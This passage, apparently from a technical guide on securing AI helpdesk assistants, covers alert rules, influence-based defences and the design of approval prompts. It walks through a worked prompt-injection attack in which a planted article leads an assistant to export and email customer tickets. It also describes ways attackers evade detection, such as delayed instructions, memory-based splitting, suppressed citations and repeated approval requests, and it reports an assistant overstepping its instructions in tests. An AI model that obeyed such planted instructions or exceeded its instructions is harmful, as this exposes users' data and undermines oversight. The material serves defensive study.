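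The defence treated the malicious tool's results as untrusted and the contents of sensitive local files as confidential, and it checked a policy before later calls. With the model GLM-4.6, attack success rates were:

| Attacker's goal | No defence | FIDES-style defence |
|---|---|---|
| Get a secret key from a local file and pass it to the malicious tool | 65.9% | 20.6% |
| Add the attacker's tool server to the assistant's settings | 64.3% | 22.9% |
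| Make the user's task fail | 92.9% | 11.1% |

For a fourth goal, wasting the user's money through repeated calls, the defence reduced the cost from 32.4 times the normal amount to 9.0 times. The assistant still called the malicious tool in more than 80% of tasks for each of the three goals in the table, but the defence mostly prevented what the attacker wanted to happen after the call.

The attacks that still succeed fall outside the FIDES guarantee. FIDES assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy, and here the attacker wrote one. That description reaches the main model before any tool returns a result, so labelling the results as untrusted comes too late to affect the choice of tool. The guarantee also doesn't cover making a task fail, because a false result or an early stop can do that without any forbidden call.

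The stolen keys need a different explanation, since a correct permitted-flow policy should block a call that sends a confidential key to an outsider's tool. The defence may have missed a label, its policy may have allowed the call, or the scoring may have been wrong. A language model judged whether these attacks succeeded, and Costa and colleagues found that even AgentDojo's fixed checks sometimes count a blocked call as a success. Li, Wang and colleagues don't establish which explanation is right. They distinguish their configuration from the original FIDES and limit their conclusions to the set-up they tested.

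The result matters most to operators whose assistants choose tools from a public registry. Dana's helpdesk has a short, fixed list of tools, so the operator can read every description and control who changes them. If the operator later adds a tool from an outside supplier, that supplier can write text that the software treats as trusted, so any update to the tool's description needs the same review as the original.

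## Alerts for answers that cite new low-trust sources and send data out

Blocking rules leave gaps because an operator will allow some outbound actions on purpose, such as replies to customers, and others by accident, such as when somebody forgets a label. Operators can partly cover these gaps with an alert that fires when the assistant reads something a stranger recently posted and then sends data out.

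### The rule

For a session *s*, a retrieved document *d* and an action *a*, the rule is

$$\text{Alert}(s) \iff \exists\, d, a \in s:\ \text{Trust}(d) \le 1 \,\land\, \text{Age}(d) \le N \,\land\, \text{Outbound}(a) \,\land\, t_{\text{read}}(d) < t(a)$$

The alert fires when the model retrieves a community post or web page that changed within the last *N* days and then takes an outbound action in the same session. A narrower version fires only if the assistant's answer also cites that document.

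A session lasts as long as the host keeps the same context. A document's age is the time since its last change. A live web page always counts as new because the helpdesk can't determine when its owner last edited it. In the examples here, *N* is seven days.

The rule leaves out customer tickets, which have trust level 2. Outsiders write every ticket and most are new, so including them would raise an alert for nearly every reply to a customer. For tickets, the operator can instead raise an alert when the assistant reads a ticket and then sends data to anyone except that ticket's contact address or a colleague allowed to read it. This condition would still miss the Supabase attack, in which Cursor wrote the stolen tokens into the attacker's own ticket.

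### What the log has to record

The rule joins events from the search tool, the model and the mail tool, so the host program has to record them under one session number.

| Record | Fields | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Session | Session number, user, access token's identifier | Joins the other records and lets the operator stop the session |
| Retrieved passage | Document identifier, trust level, last change, hash, time of retrieval | Shows what the model had read, and which version |
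| Tool call | Time, tool, recipient or destination, number of records, whether the call ran | Shows what left, and when |
| Answer | Time, documents cited, addresses of any images and links | Covers citations and data sent by display |
| Saved memory or file | Documents the model had read when it wrote the entry | Connects one session with a later one |

The log should keep the trust level as it stood at the time of retrieval, because a reviewer may change it later.

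Ordinary security software doesn't collect most of this. *ADR* (Li, Hu et al., 2026) describes a system that Uber built to monitor its employees' AI assistants. It notes that conventional tools on a laptop record file writes and network connections but not the prompt or reasoning that led to them. Uber's sensor reconstructs each session from the assistant's local records, including the user's prompts, the model's reasoning, and every tool call with its arguments and results. An analyst can then compare what the user asked for with what the assistant did, for example when a user asks for a summary of a Jira ticket and the assistant reads login keys and makes a web request.

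Such a log is itself sensitive. Uber keeps its records for 13 months, restricts them to security staff and uses automated scanning to remove secrets where possible. A helpdesk can reduce the risk by logging ticket numbers instead of ticket text, since the rule doesn't use the text.

### The helpdesk attack under the rule

The host can run the rule each time the model proposes a call:

```
for each call c that the model proposes in session s:
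    suspects = documents retrieved earlier in s
               with trust <= 1 and last change within 7 days
    if outbound(c) and suspects is not empty:
        raise an alert with s, c and suspects
        if holding is switched on:
            wait for a decision before running c
```

The host also has to run the same check before it displays an answer containing a remote image. With invented times, the attack on Dana's assistant looks like this:

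| Time | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | Dana asks about the sign-in error | No suspects yet |
| 14:00:02 | The search returns the planted article, at level 1 and changed two days ago | The article becomes a suspect |
| 14:00:05 | The model exports tickets to Dana's private folder | No alert, because nobody new can read the file |
| 14:00:08 | The model proposes an email to an outside address | Alert |
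| 14:00:12 | The answer cites the article | The narrower version raises its alert |

The narrower version, which matches on citations, fires four seconds too late. A model normally writes its answer after it has finished calling tools, so this rule can't stop an email sent in the same turn. An operator who wants to hold suspicious emails has to match on retrieval instead.

### Alerting afterwards or holding the action

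An alert sent after the email has gone can't protect the tickets in that file, but it can help prevent further thefts. In the earlier case, ten support workers were fooled in one day, each with an export cap of 50 tickets. If the thefts were spread evenly over an eight-hour shift, there would be one every 48 minutes. If the security team removed the article an hour after the first alert, the company would lose two files, or 100 tickets, instead of 500. The team could also change any passwords in the stolen tickets before the attacker used them. Alerts are more useful against slow leaks, such as ZombieAgent's one character per request, because stopping the session after the first request protects most of the data.

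Holding the email would protect the whole file, provided the reviewer refused to release it. An alert may come too late. At Uber, Li, Hu and colleagues' system found hundreds of cases in which employees' passwords and keys had left the company network, but the exposure had often already happened by the time an alert appeared. The sensor ran only once an hour, and there were too many alerts for people to review by hand. Uber added a check that scans prompts for credentials and can block them before they reach the assistant. Of the 212 credentials it flagged, 206 were real, a precision of 97.2%.

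That check worked well because passwords and keys have recognisable patterns. A stolen ticket looks like any other ticket, so a person has to review Dana's held email. The operator must also decide what happens if nobody reviews it. Releasing the email after an hour would let through an attack at night, while cancelling it would lose a legitimate reply to a customer. Cancelling is safer if the host tells the user, who can then send the message by hand.

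### How many alerts are real

Suppose the helpdesk's assistants give 10,000 answers a day, each in its own session. Of these, 2% cite a new low-trust source and 3% involve sending data out. If the two are independent, the number of harmless sessions that match the narrower version is

$$10{,}000 \times 0.02 \times 0.03 = 6 \text{ per day}$$

Now suppose one attack happens every 50 days and the rule catches 90% of them. That gives 0.018 real alerts a day, so the share of alerts that are real is

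$$\frac{0.018}{6 + 0.018} \approx 0.3\%$$

In 50 days, the security team would investigate 300 false alerts and, on average, 0.9 real ones.

The rule wrongly flags only 0.06% of harmless answers, but attacks are so rare that only 0.3% of its alerts are real. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, traces the formal analysis of this problem, the base-rate fallacy, to Axelsson. It also cites measurements from one large security centre where only about 0.01% of daily alerts related to true attacks, so 0.3% is good by comparison.

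Whether 0.3% is good enough depends mainly on the reviewers' workload. Reviewing 300 alerts at ten minutes each takes 50 hours, which a company might reasonably spend to catch one theft of customer data. The larger danger is that reviewers stop checking alerts carefully after months of false alarms. The survey measures part of this as the uninvestigated rate, the share of alerts on which nobody makes a decision. If reviewers skipped half of the alerts at random, the helpdesk would catch 45% of attacks instead of 90%.

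### New recipients and linked events

Alerting only when the recipient is also new removes most of the false alerts. Suppose every attack sends data to a recipient that nobody at the helpdesk has used before, but only 5% of legitimate outbound actions do. The extra condition then cuts false alerts from 300 to 15 in 50 days without missing any more attacks, and about 5.7% of the remaining alerts are real.

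An alert limited to new recipients will miss an attacker who has already written to the helpdesk as a customer and received a reply. The condition must also cover web addresses, upload accounts and shared folders, or the alert will miss data sent by routes other than email.

Independence is doubtful too. A support worker who looks up an unusual error often does so in order to write to a customer about it, so answers that cite community posts may send data out more often than other answers. Suppose 15% of them do, instead of 3%:

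| Condition | False alerts in 50 days | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| Independent events | 300 | 0.3% |
| Independent events, new recipient required | 15 | 5.7% |
| Linked events | 1,500 | 0.06% |
| Linked events, new recipient required | 75 | 1.2% |

Answers that cite new community posts might also be less likely to send data out, if people mostly read those posts to solve their own problems. An operator can check this easily by running the rule on a month of old logs with alerts turned off and counting the matches. A month with few matches may still underestimate how many alerts to expect, because a product launch brings new posts and new customers at the same time.

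Grouping alerts by document makes the worst case more manageable. If 1,500 alerts involve only 60 posts, a reviewer can read each post once and close all its alerts together. At three minutes a post, that takes three hours instead of 250 hours. An approval should apply only to the version the reviewer read, so that an edited post raises a new alert.

### Retrieved, cited, influential and authorised

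The rule uses retrieval or citation as a stand-in for what the operator really cares about, which is whether a stranger's text caused an action that the user didn't authorise. These are four separate properties, and they come apart in ordinary cases:

| Case | Retrieved | Cited | Influential | Authorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model obeys the planted article and cites it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
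| The model obeys the planted article but cites only a staff article | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Dana asks for a fix to be emailed to a customer, and the fix comes from a community post | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The search returns a community post that the model ignores, and Dana's email goes out as she asked | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The model writes the citations, so an attacker can influence them. The planted article could include a request to cite only the official documentation. If the model complied, the narrower version of the rule would miss the theft. The attacker can't hide the retrieval this way, because the host program records it.

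Matching on retrieved sources instead of cited ones produces more alerts, because a search returns many passages that the answer never uses. If 8% of answers retrieve a new low-trust source and 2% cite one, and neither is correlated with sending data out, false alerts rise from 6 to 24 a day. Even if the rule caught every attack, only about 0.08% of alerts would be real. Matching on retrieval is still the better choice, because the citation rule's 90% catch rate lasts only until attackers start telling the model not to cite them. The operator can reduce the extra alerts by testing whether the suspect document influenced the tool call.

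### Measuring influence

The most direct test is to remove a document and see whether the model still wants to make the call. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, do this whenever the model proposes a risky action such as sending a message. For a call *Y*, a context *C* and a part of that context *X*, they calculate

$$\Delta_X(Y) = \log P(Y \mid C) - \log P(Y \mid C \setminus X)$$

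where *P* is the probability that the model proposes the call. A large value means that the call depended heavily on *X*. They compare the value for each tool result with the value for the user's request. By default, they treat a result as suspicious if it contributed more than the user did.

In the attack on Dana's assistant, suppose the email has a probability of 0.5 with the full context, 0.4 without Dana's question and 0.0005 without the planted article. With natural logarithms, Dana's question scores 0.2 and the article 6.9, so CausalArmor would flag the article. Another model then rewrites the flagged text to remove instructions and keep facts. The host also blanks out the assistant's reasoning after that text, because it may repeat the attacker's instruction. The host then asks the assistant to choose an action again.

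These probabilities aren't available from many commercial models, so Kim and colleagues estimate them with a smaller model. They tested the defence on AgentDojo and on DoomArena, where a second language model follows a shopping assistant's conversation and rewrites the product catalogue to attack the assistant. On AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 0.29%. On DoomArena, the rate fell from 88.9% to 3.7% with Gemini 3 Pro, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 73.6% to 71.0%.

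Removing one source at a time can miss an instruction that appears in two sources. If the assistant retrieves two copies in separate searches, removing either one leaves the other in place, and the call stays almost as likely. If the call's probability were 0.45 after either removal, each copy would score only 0.1, less than Dana's question. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could in theory spread influence thinly, but they argue that this is hard to do in natural language, and their method held up against multi-step attacks in AgentDojo. They suggest testing groups of sources together as future work. A helpdesk could remove all the low-trust documents in a session at once, which would show that a stranger's text drove the call, but not whose text it was.

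*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rewrites retrieved text at each step instead of removing it, so that the text keeps its facts but no longer reads as a command. For example, "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should ..." The system then runs the model again with the same history and the rewritten text. If the proposed tool call doesn't reappear, the system blocks it. An exact match passes automatically, and another model judges calls that use the same tool with different arguments.

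Weakening the retrieved text works better than removing it when the task needs that text. If Dana asks for an email to a customer, the weakened ticket still contains the address, so the call should still go through. In tests by He and colleagues on AgentDojo, no fixed attack succeeded with any of the four models. They then gave an automated attacker full knowledge of the defence and 200 attempts per case. The attacker succeeded in 4 of 61 cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 6 of 61 with Llama 3.3 70B, while its success rates against other defences ranged from 25% to 82%.

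Every successful attack aimed to get the assistant to visit a particular website. The attacker only had to mention that more information was available there, and the visit looked like a sensible step in the user's task. This result shows that the test is weakest when the attacker's goal resembles the user's. It doesn't show that AttriGuard would miss a theft, because the attacker would have to do more than mention the site to get the assistant to add ticket text to the web address.

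*AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) finds the text that influenced a tool call without rerunning the assistant. It uses a model's attention weights, internal numbers that indicate how strongly each word affects the output, to pick out the passages most closely connected with the call. A monitor model then applies written rules to those passages, such as the rule that instructions needed for the user's task don't count as an injection. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, attack success fell from 22% to 1% or less, and utility fell from 73% to 71%.

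All three methods add work. AttriGuard made tasks take about three times as long, and one AgentWatcher check takes about eight seconds. Wang and colleagues therefore advise checking only high-risk calls. For the alert rule, checking 24 alerts a day would take only a little over three minutes.

### Authorised calls that look like attacks

A high influence score doesn't mean that a call is unauthorised. When Dana types "email the customer", the assistant can't write the call without the address from the ticket. *Influence Is Not Authority* (Ahad, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this reduces the accuracy of influence-based defences.

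In each of 24 matched cases, a user authorises an action that needs one particular value, such as a transfer to Alice that needs her account number. The user supplies the number in one version, and a legitimate banking tool supplies the same number in the other. The permission, the action and its effect stay the same. The cases are divided equally among sending money, sending email, adding someone to a calendar event and adding someone to Slack.

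The researchers scored both versions with a reconstruction of CausalArmor's measure, because the code they needed wasn't available. In all 24 cases, moving the value from the user to the tool made the action look more like an attack. This held whether Llama or Gemma did the scoring.

They then replaced the authorised action with an unauthorised one of the same kind, such as a transfer to Mallory instead of Alice. On average, the unauthorised actions scored as more like attacks than the authorised ones. But harmlessly moving a value from the user to a tool changed the score more, on average, than making the action unauthorised. No single threshold separated authorised from unauthorised actions well. With the threshold set to flag no authorised actions in the comparison, the score caught only 25% of unauthorised ones with Llama and 37.5% with Gemma.

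Ahad and colleagues also ran the matched cases through AttriGuard and AgentWatcher. AttriGuard blocked 47.1% of authorised actions (113 of 240 runs) and 36.3% of unauthorised ones (87 of 240). The 95% confidence interval puts the block rate for unauthorised actions between 36.3 percentage points lower and 14.6 points higher than the rate for authorised ones. AttriGuard therefore didn't reliably block unauthorised actions more often, but the result doesn't show that it tends to block them less often either.

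AttriGuard's automatic pass explains much of this. AttriGuard let a call through without further review when the second run produced exactly the same call, which happened for 57.5% of unauthorised actions but only 29.2% of authorised ones. Among the calls that reached the judging model, AttriGuard blocked 85% of the unauthorised ones and 66% of the authorised ones.

AgentWatcher did better when the outside text agreed with the user, flagging 4 of 24 authorised actions and 21 of 24 unauthorised ones. When the outside text contradicted the user, it flagged all 48 actions. Flagging them all could be a reasonable response to a suspicious document, but a reviewer can't tell from the alert whether the proposed email is the one Dana asked for. In a separate comparison on 200 inputs, AgentWatcher reduced attack success from 16% to zero, but it also reduced utility from 60% to 28%, a much larger loss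 than Wang and colleagues reported.

### What influence is good for

In the same study, Ahad and colleagues tested AttriGuard on 14 complete tasks, 420 runs in all, and recorded the final outcome rather than which calls it blocked. When the outside text contradicted the user, AttriGuard reduced the rate of unauthorised outcomes from 24.3% of runs to 2.9%. The rate of authorised outcomes rose from 54.3% to 67.1%, though that increase could be due to chance. The researchers had predicted that contradictory text would make AttriGuard prevent more of the outcomes users had authorised, but the result was in the opposite direction.

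After AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised calls, the assistant still completed the authorised action in 12 of those runs. But when AttriGuard blocked nine authorised calls, the assistant never achieved the authorised outcome. The conflicting text was a single fixed instruction, so an adaptive attacker might succeed more than 2.9% of the time.

Influence is therefore useful evidence about where a call came from, and a separate check has to decide whether the call may run. Surapani and colleagues propose much the same division. They keep one record of who delegated authority to whom and another of where content came from, and consult both at each tool call. For the alert rule, the operator can compare each suspicious call with the permissions derived from the user's request:

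| | Dana's request covers the call | Dana's request doesn't cover the call |
|---|---|---|
| **Low-trust text was influential** | Usually a normal use of retrieved facts; check the recipient | Probable injection; investigate first |
| **Low-trust text was not influential** | Lowest priority | Probable model error or a missed source |

This ordering puts the planted article at the top of the queue because Dana asked only how to fix a sign-in error. The ordering is less reliable when the request is vague.

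### Attackers who wait or split the work

An attacker can get past any rule based on age by waiting, in this case for eight days. Raising *N* to 30 would catch an eight-day wait, but if it raised the share of answers that cite a new source from 2% to 6%, alerts would triple. Treating a post as new until seven days after the assistant first retrieves it would add fewer alerts, and an article about a rare error would stay new for as long as nobody asked about that error. An attacker could still publish an instruction that takes effect only after a certain date. The assistant may retrieve the article harmlessly for weeks, so only someone who reads the article will notice the instruction.

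An attack split between sessions is harder to detect. If the planted article gets the assistant to save the article's instruction as a memory, a later session can act on it without retrieving the article. The rule catches this only if it treats the memory entry as a low-trust document that counts as new from the day the assistant wrote it. The rule must treat files the same way. An export to Dana's private folder raises no alert, but if a later session shares that folder, the host needs a record that the file came from a session with a suspect document.

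An attacker could also publish fifty harmless posts on common errors. These would raise many false alerts and might persuade the security team to relax the rule before the malicious article appears. Grouping alerts by document and by the account that posted it would limit this, since the team could cover all fifty posts with one decision.

### Rules already in use

The combined rule appears to have no published false-alarm rate and no documented deployment. Companies have alerts for parts of it. The Palo Alto Networks alert on unusual changes to a knowledge base covers the arrival of a document but not what an assistant does after reading it, and its documentation gives no false-alarm rate. Security Arsenal describes a closer match, a rule that detects AI agents connecting to rare or newly observed destinations after taking in content. This resembles the "new recipient" condition but doesn't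 test who wrote the content.

The best measured evidence comes from Uber, whose system looks for many kinds of misuse across more than 7,200 computers and over 10,000 sessions a day. A cheap model screens every session, and a more capable one investigates the suspicious ones, using company policies, the source code of tools and a library of known attacks. Of the alerts analysts reviewed, 34% were true, 17% were true but harmless, mostly from the company's own security testers, and 49% were false.

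These figures are far better than the 0.3% in the example, but most of Uber's true alerts concerned a different kind of event, exposed passwords and keys, which are common. Li, Hu and colleagues describe other kinds of attack as exceedingly rare in production, so the 34% doesn't show how the system would perform on planted articles alone.

The system's test results would have been a poor guide to its performance in use. It detected 28 of 42 attacks on the researchers' own benchmark, with no false alarms in 260 harmless tasks, and all 38 attacks on AgentDojo, with three false alarms in 55 harmless tasks. A system with a true false-alarm rate of about 1.15% could still raise none in 260 tasks, but that rate would mean 115 false alarms in 10,000 harmless sessions. A helpdesk should therefore measure its alert rule on its own traffic before letting the rule hold emails.

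### After an alert

The response to an alert about the planted article should start with steps that are easy to undo, whether the email has gone out or is still waiting.

1. The host stops the session and cancels any waiting calls. Refusing the email alone isn't enough, because the article is still in the context. In the version of AttriGuard that Ahad and colleagues tested, a block could also cause the next group of calls to run unchecked, and 18 of 168 privileged calls escaped inspection this way.
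2. The authorisation server revokes the session's tokens. Since an issued token may keep working until it expires, the ticket and mail systems should also reject calls with that session number.
3. The search tool stops returning the article. The operator keeps a copy, with its hash and the account that posted it, as evidence.
4. An analyst reads the article and compares the proposed email with Dana's request. If both are harmless, the analyst restores the article, releases the email and records a false alarm, so that the helpdesk can measure its own rate.
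5. If the attack is real, the analyst searches the log for every session that retrieved the article, including sessions that raised no alert, and for memories, summaries and files that came from it. The same search covers other posts from that account and posts with similar text.
6. The company works out which tickets left, changes any passwords or keys in them and tells the affected customers.

The first three steps can run automatically, but with several false alerts a day, they must cause little disruption. Revoking all of Dana's logins over a harmless email would stop her work, while revoking one session's token would only make her start a new chat. Hiding a community post for an hour does little harm if a person then reviews it. Permanent deletion should wait for the analyst, because otherwise an attacker who learned what triggers an alert could set one off to get legitimate articles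 deleted.

The search in step 5 can matter more than the original alert. If 100 sessions retrieved the article, the earlier 1% chance of obeying gives one expected theft, which may not have happened in the session that raised the alert. Some sessions may have exported tickets but not yet sent them, and those files are still in private folders where the operator can delete them.

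## Asking a person to approve the action

Many of these controls rely on a person to decide. Progent needs a person to approve wider rules, a label policy can request approval instead of blocking, and an alert can hold an email until a reviewer decides. A person is needed because a legitimate exception can look just like a theft. If Dana wants a ticket file sent to a new contractor, the recipient is unfamiliar and outside the company, as in the attack, and only Dana knows that she wants it sent. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found that 15 of 21 production systems ask for approval while the assistant works.

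### What makes an approval meaningful

An approval is meaningful if the person sees what will happen, can judge it, and can refuse without losing much. Each condition can fail on its own. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes an approval prompt that shows the command to run a setup script but not what the script will do. Dana might see an email address and not know whether it belongs to the customer. If refusing to send an email also ended her session and lost twenty minutes of work, she would have a reason to approve it anyway.

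*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115. It recommends that permission systems distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach. For example, Dana should be able to refuse the email and still get her answer about the sign-in error.

### Two prompts for the same theft

Suppose exports run with Dana's rights and no cap, and her 900 tickets come from seven customers. A bare prompt would appear when the model proposes the export:

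> Allow export?
>
> Yes / No

Dana can't tell from this how many tickets are involved. The host can't name a recipient either, because the model hasn't proposed the email yet. Since the file goes to her private folder, the host can let the export run and ask at the email, when it has all the facts:

| Text on the prompt | Where the host gets it |
|---|---|
| Send 900 tickets outside the company? | The attached file and the recipient's address |
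| You asked: "How do I fix the sign-in error in this ticket?" | Dana's message, word for word |
| To: records@ticket-backup.example, which the helpdesk has never written to | The email call and the mail log |
| Attached: tickets from 7 customers, exported a few seconds ago | The ticket system's export record |
| Read before this: a post by a member of the public, changed two days ago | The article's provenance record |
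| You can't undo this after sending | The operator's description of the mail tool |
| Don't send / Send | Fixed buttons |

Dana can now compare her question with the proposed email, and they plainly don't match. The host marks the post only as "read before this" because it hasn't tested whether the post influenced the call.

### How often people say yes

Users accept 93% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a developer report by John Hughes from March 2026. The report doesn't break this figure down by user or type of action. Li and colleagues cite it in their ToolFence paper when they remark that users accept the vast majority of prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the share at 97%.

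These rates don't measure whether people read the prompts. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user will accept 97% of them. A better test is to insert a request that everyone should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers by replacing one prompt in each coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, which checks actions in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

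The testers had none of their own data at risk, and Anthropic was about to make the classifier the default, so real users may do better than 13.6%. Low stakes are a weaker explanation for the fall during a session, unless the people who reached 50 prompts were careless from the start.

Some users avoid the prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. Of the 290 incident reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 involved users who had approved everything in advance, and 31 involved prompts that didn't explain what the action would do.

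The helpdesk also can't count on Dana becoming suspicious on her own. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with an assistant that an attacker had compromised. Only 8.6% noticed the attack, and technical experts did worse in some scenarios. Security warnings often increased people's trust in the assistant. The researchers concluded that a warning should interrupt the work and be easy to check.

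### Whether better prompts help

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) contains the most direct comparison of approval prompts. In one scenario, a user allows an assistant to send an auditor only summary totals, but the assistant attaches a file built from the raw invoices. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so a reviewer can recognise the problem only by connecting the file to the invoices it was built from.

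Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, using one of four prompts:

| Prompt | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Those details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

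Most of the improvement came from adding information. The benefit of reorganising it is uncertain, because the adjusted improvement was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each of the last two prompts.

If these rates applied to Dana, the expected loss of 9 tickets per request would fall to about 5 with the short description and 2.2 with the best prompt. If she approved harmful requests as often as Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands (86.4%), it would be 7.8. The cap of 50 tickets reduces the expected loss to 0.5 even if Dana approves everything. The volunteers probably caught a larger share of attacks than Dana would, because half of their requests were harmful, whereas she might approve thousands of legitimate emails before she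 sees an attack.

### Whether fewer prompts help

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested ways to reduce the number of approval prompts with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action. A second decided only on the actions that a model referred to them. A third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

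| Arrangement | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model refers some actions | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Users' own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who set their own rules blocked unrequested actions least often, mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. For private data, a "never" rule would have blocked every unrequested action without affecting the task, but 23 of 35 people chose "ask".

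This is consistent with Anthropic's finding that attention fades, because 18 actions are too few to tire most people. Users might also welcome some of the unrequested actions, such as a call to the airport to confirm a flight. But the result means that showing people fewer prompts won't necessarily make them more careful with the rest.

People may be more critical of larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents but only 3% of single permission requests, though they may reject a plan because they prefer another method rather than because it is dangerous. Timing also matters. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 participants finished tasks 13.54% faster when they confirmed at intermediate steps, and 81% preferred this to confirming only at the end. These figures don't show whether people caught more attacks.

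Yan suggests that an assistant could learn from repeated approvals, for example by proposing a rule that allows emails to a recipient if the user has often approved them before. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. The helpdesk can address both points by having Dana confirm each proposed rule and limiting each rule to one recipient.

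### When the attacker influences the prompt

If the model writes the approval prompt, the attacker's article can influence the prompt as well as the email. Dana might then approve the theft because the prompt describes it as a routine backup. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) gives a similar example of a web page button that says it saves a draft but actually transfers money. A careful person would approve the transfer if the prompt repeated the button's label, but could refuse it if the prompt showed the real action and recipient.

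*Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) measured the difference using 15 language models as approvers. In one attack, the assistant sent a report to the user's boss as requested but added a hidden copy to an outsider. All 15 models approved when they read the assistant's description, and all 15 refused when they read a prompt that separate software had built from the call. Across 23 attacks, the models caught 30% from the assistant's descriptions and 98% from the software's prompts. With the software's prompts, they also refused 16% of harmless requests, mostly because the test messages contained placeholder text. The study included no human approvers, so it shows which prompts contain the necessary facts but doesn't measure how often Dana would notice them.

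The host should therefore build the prompt from the call and the host's own records, as in the table for Dana's email, and leave out the model's explanation. In a simulation where the approver believed whatever the assistant wrote, attacks succeeded 54% of the time when the accurate prompt came with the explanation, and 5% of the time without it.

Some of the facts are text that an attacker wrote. The planted article could be titled "Export approved by the security team", and a file name can mislead in the same way. The host can identify the source by its author and show its title only in a box marked as outside text. It also needs to reveal blank characters and long padding that could push a recipient out of view.

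The approval must then apply only to the call Dana saw. European payment rules similarly tie a payer's approval code to one amount and one payee, and changing either invalidates the code. Kodathala and colleagues tested eight programs for running assistants and found that four allowed the action to be changed after approval. Dana must also answer with a button that the model can't press, rather than by typing "yes" in a chat where the model can write.

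A compromised assistant can also keep asking until somebody gives in. None of the seven programs the researchers tested for this limited repeated requests within a run. Their own system allows one open request per session and locks the assistant out after three refusals. Even so, repeated requests succeeded 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated approver. For an email as dangerous as the one in Dana's case, a single refusal should block any further requests about it in that session.

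### Should a person confirm every consequential action?

Wang and colleagues argue that human participation is necessary because requests are often imprecise, some of the missing facts are known only to the user, and an attacker can manipulate a model that judges calls. They report that in April 2026 none of their 21 systems relied on a model alone to decide whether an action was safe. They concede that constantly asking for approval turns users into "OK-button machines", and they also count rules that people set in advance as participation.

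Some products have asked users to approve each action. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) examined five commercial assistants in May and June. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by its permission settings, and they found no way to grant approval in advance. They concluded that commercial assistants often make users choose between frequent prompts and automatic reviewers that users can't inspect or control well.

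Microsoft disagrees, arguing that routine human approval scales poorly and makes users less vigilant. It would consult the user only when it matters, such as when data might reach someone who couldn't read it before. Anthropic has gone furthest by making its classifier the default for many Claude Code users in August, so Wang and colleagues' count is now out of date. The classifier receives the user's messages and the proposed calls, but not the documents the assistant read or the assistant's explanations, so instructions planted in an article can't reach it directly. After the classifier blocks three calls in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

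Automatic review also makes mistakes. In Anthropic's March tests, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions, often because it mistook something the user had said earlier for consent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. A careful reviewer might well do better than the classifier, but the tests of ordinary users suggest that few stay careful for long.

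The measurements suggest that software should decide most cases and ask people only for facts it lacks. Hossain and colleagues tested only the software's part, with a program that tracks where each file came from. In 120 attack runs per model, it reduced unauthorised actions from 52 to 6 with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other, without asking anyone. Each model completed four fewer of 120 legitimate tasks. The program returns "unknown" when its records are incomplete. In a test with missing records, refusing all such cases reduced legitimate work to 76.7%, so the researchers suggest sending them to a person and stating the missing fact, though they didn't test this.

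### Who should approve

A call needs both permission and a request, so who should approve it depends on which of the two is in doubt. Dana's approval can establish that she wants an email sent, but it can't give her permission she doesn't have. Surapani and colleagues point out that a user may request something the operator's policy prohibits.

| Question | Approver |
|---|---|
| Did Dana want this email sent? | Dana |
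| May she export more than 50 tickets for a quarterly report? | Her manager |
| May a new contractor read this customer's tickets? | The person responsible for that customer's data |

Sending every approval request to a manager would look stricter but could be less effective. A manager who gets five requests a day from each of 20 support workers has 100 to review, knows less about Dana's requests than she does, and may assume she has already checked them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes a similar point about one reviewer serving many assistants, though its fatigue curve comes from a simulation. Data owners have the same problem if the helpdesk consults them about routine replies.

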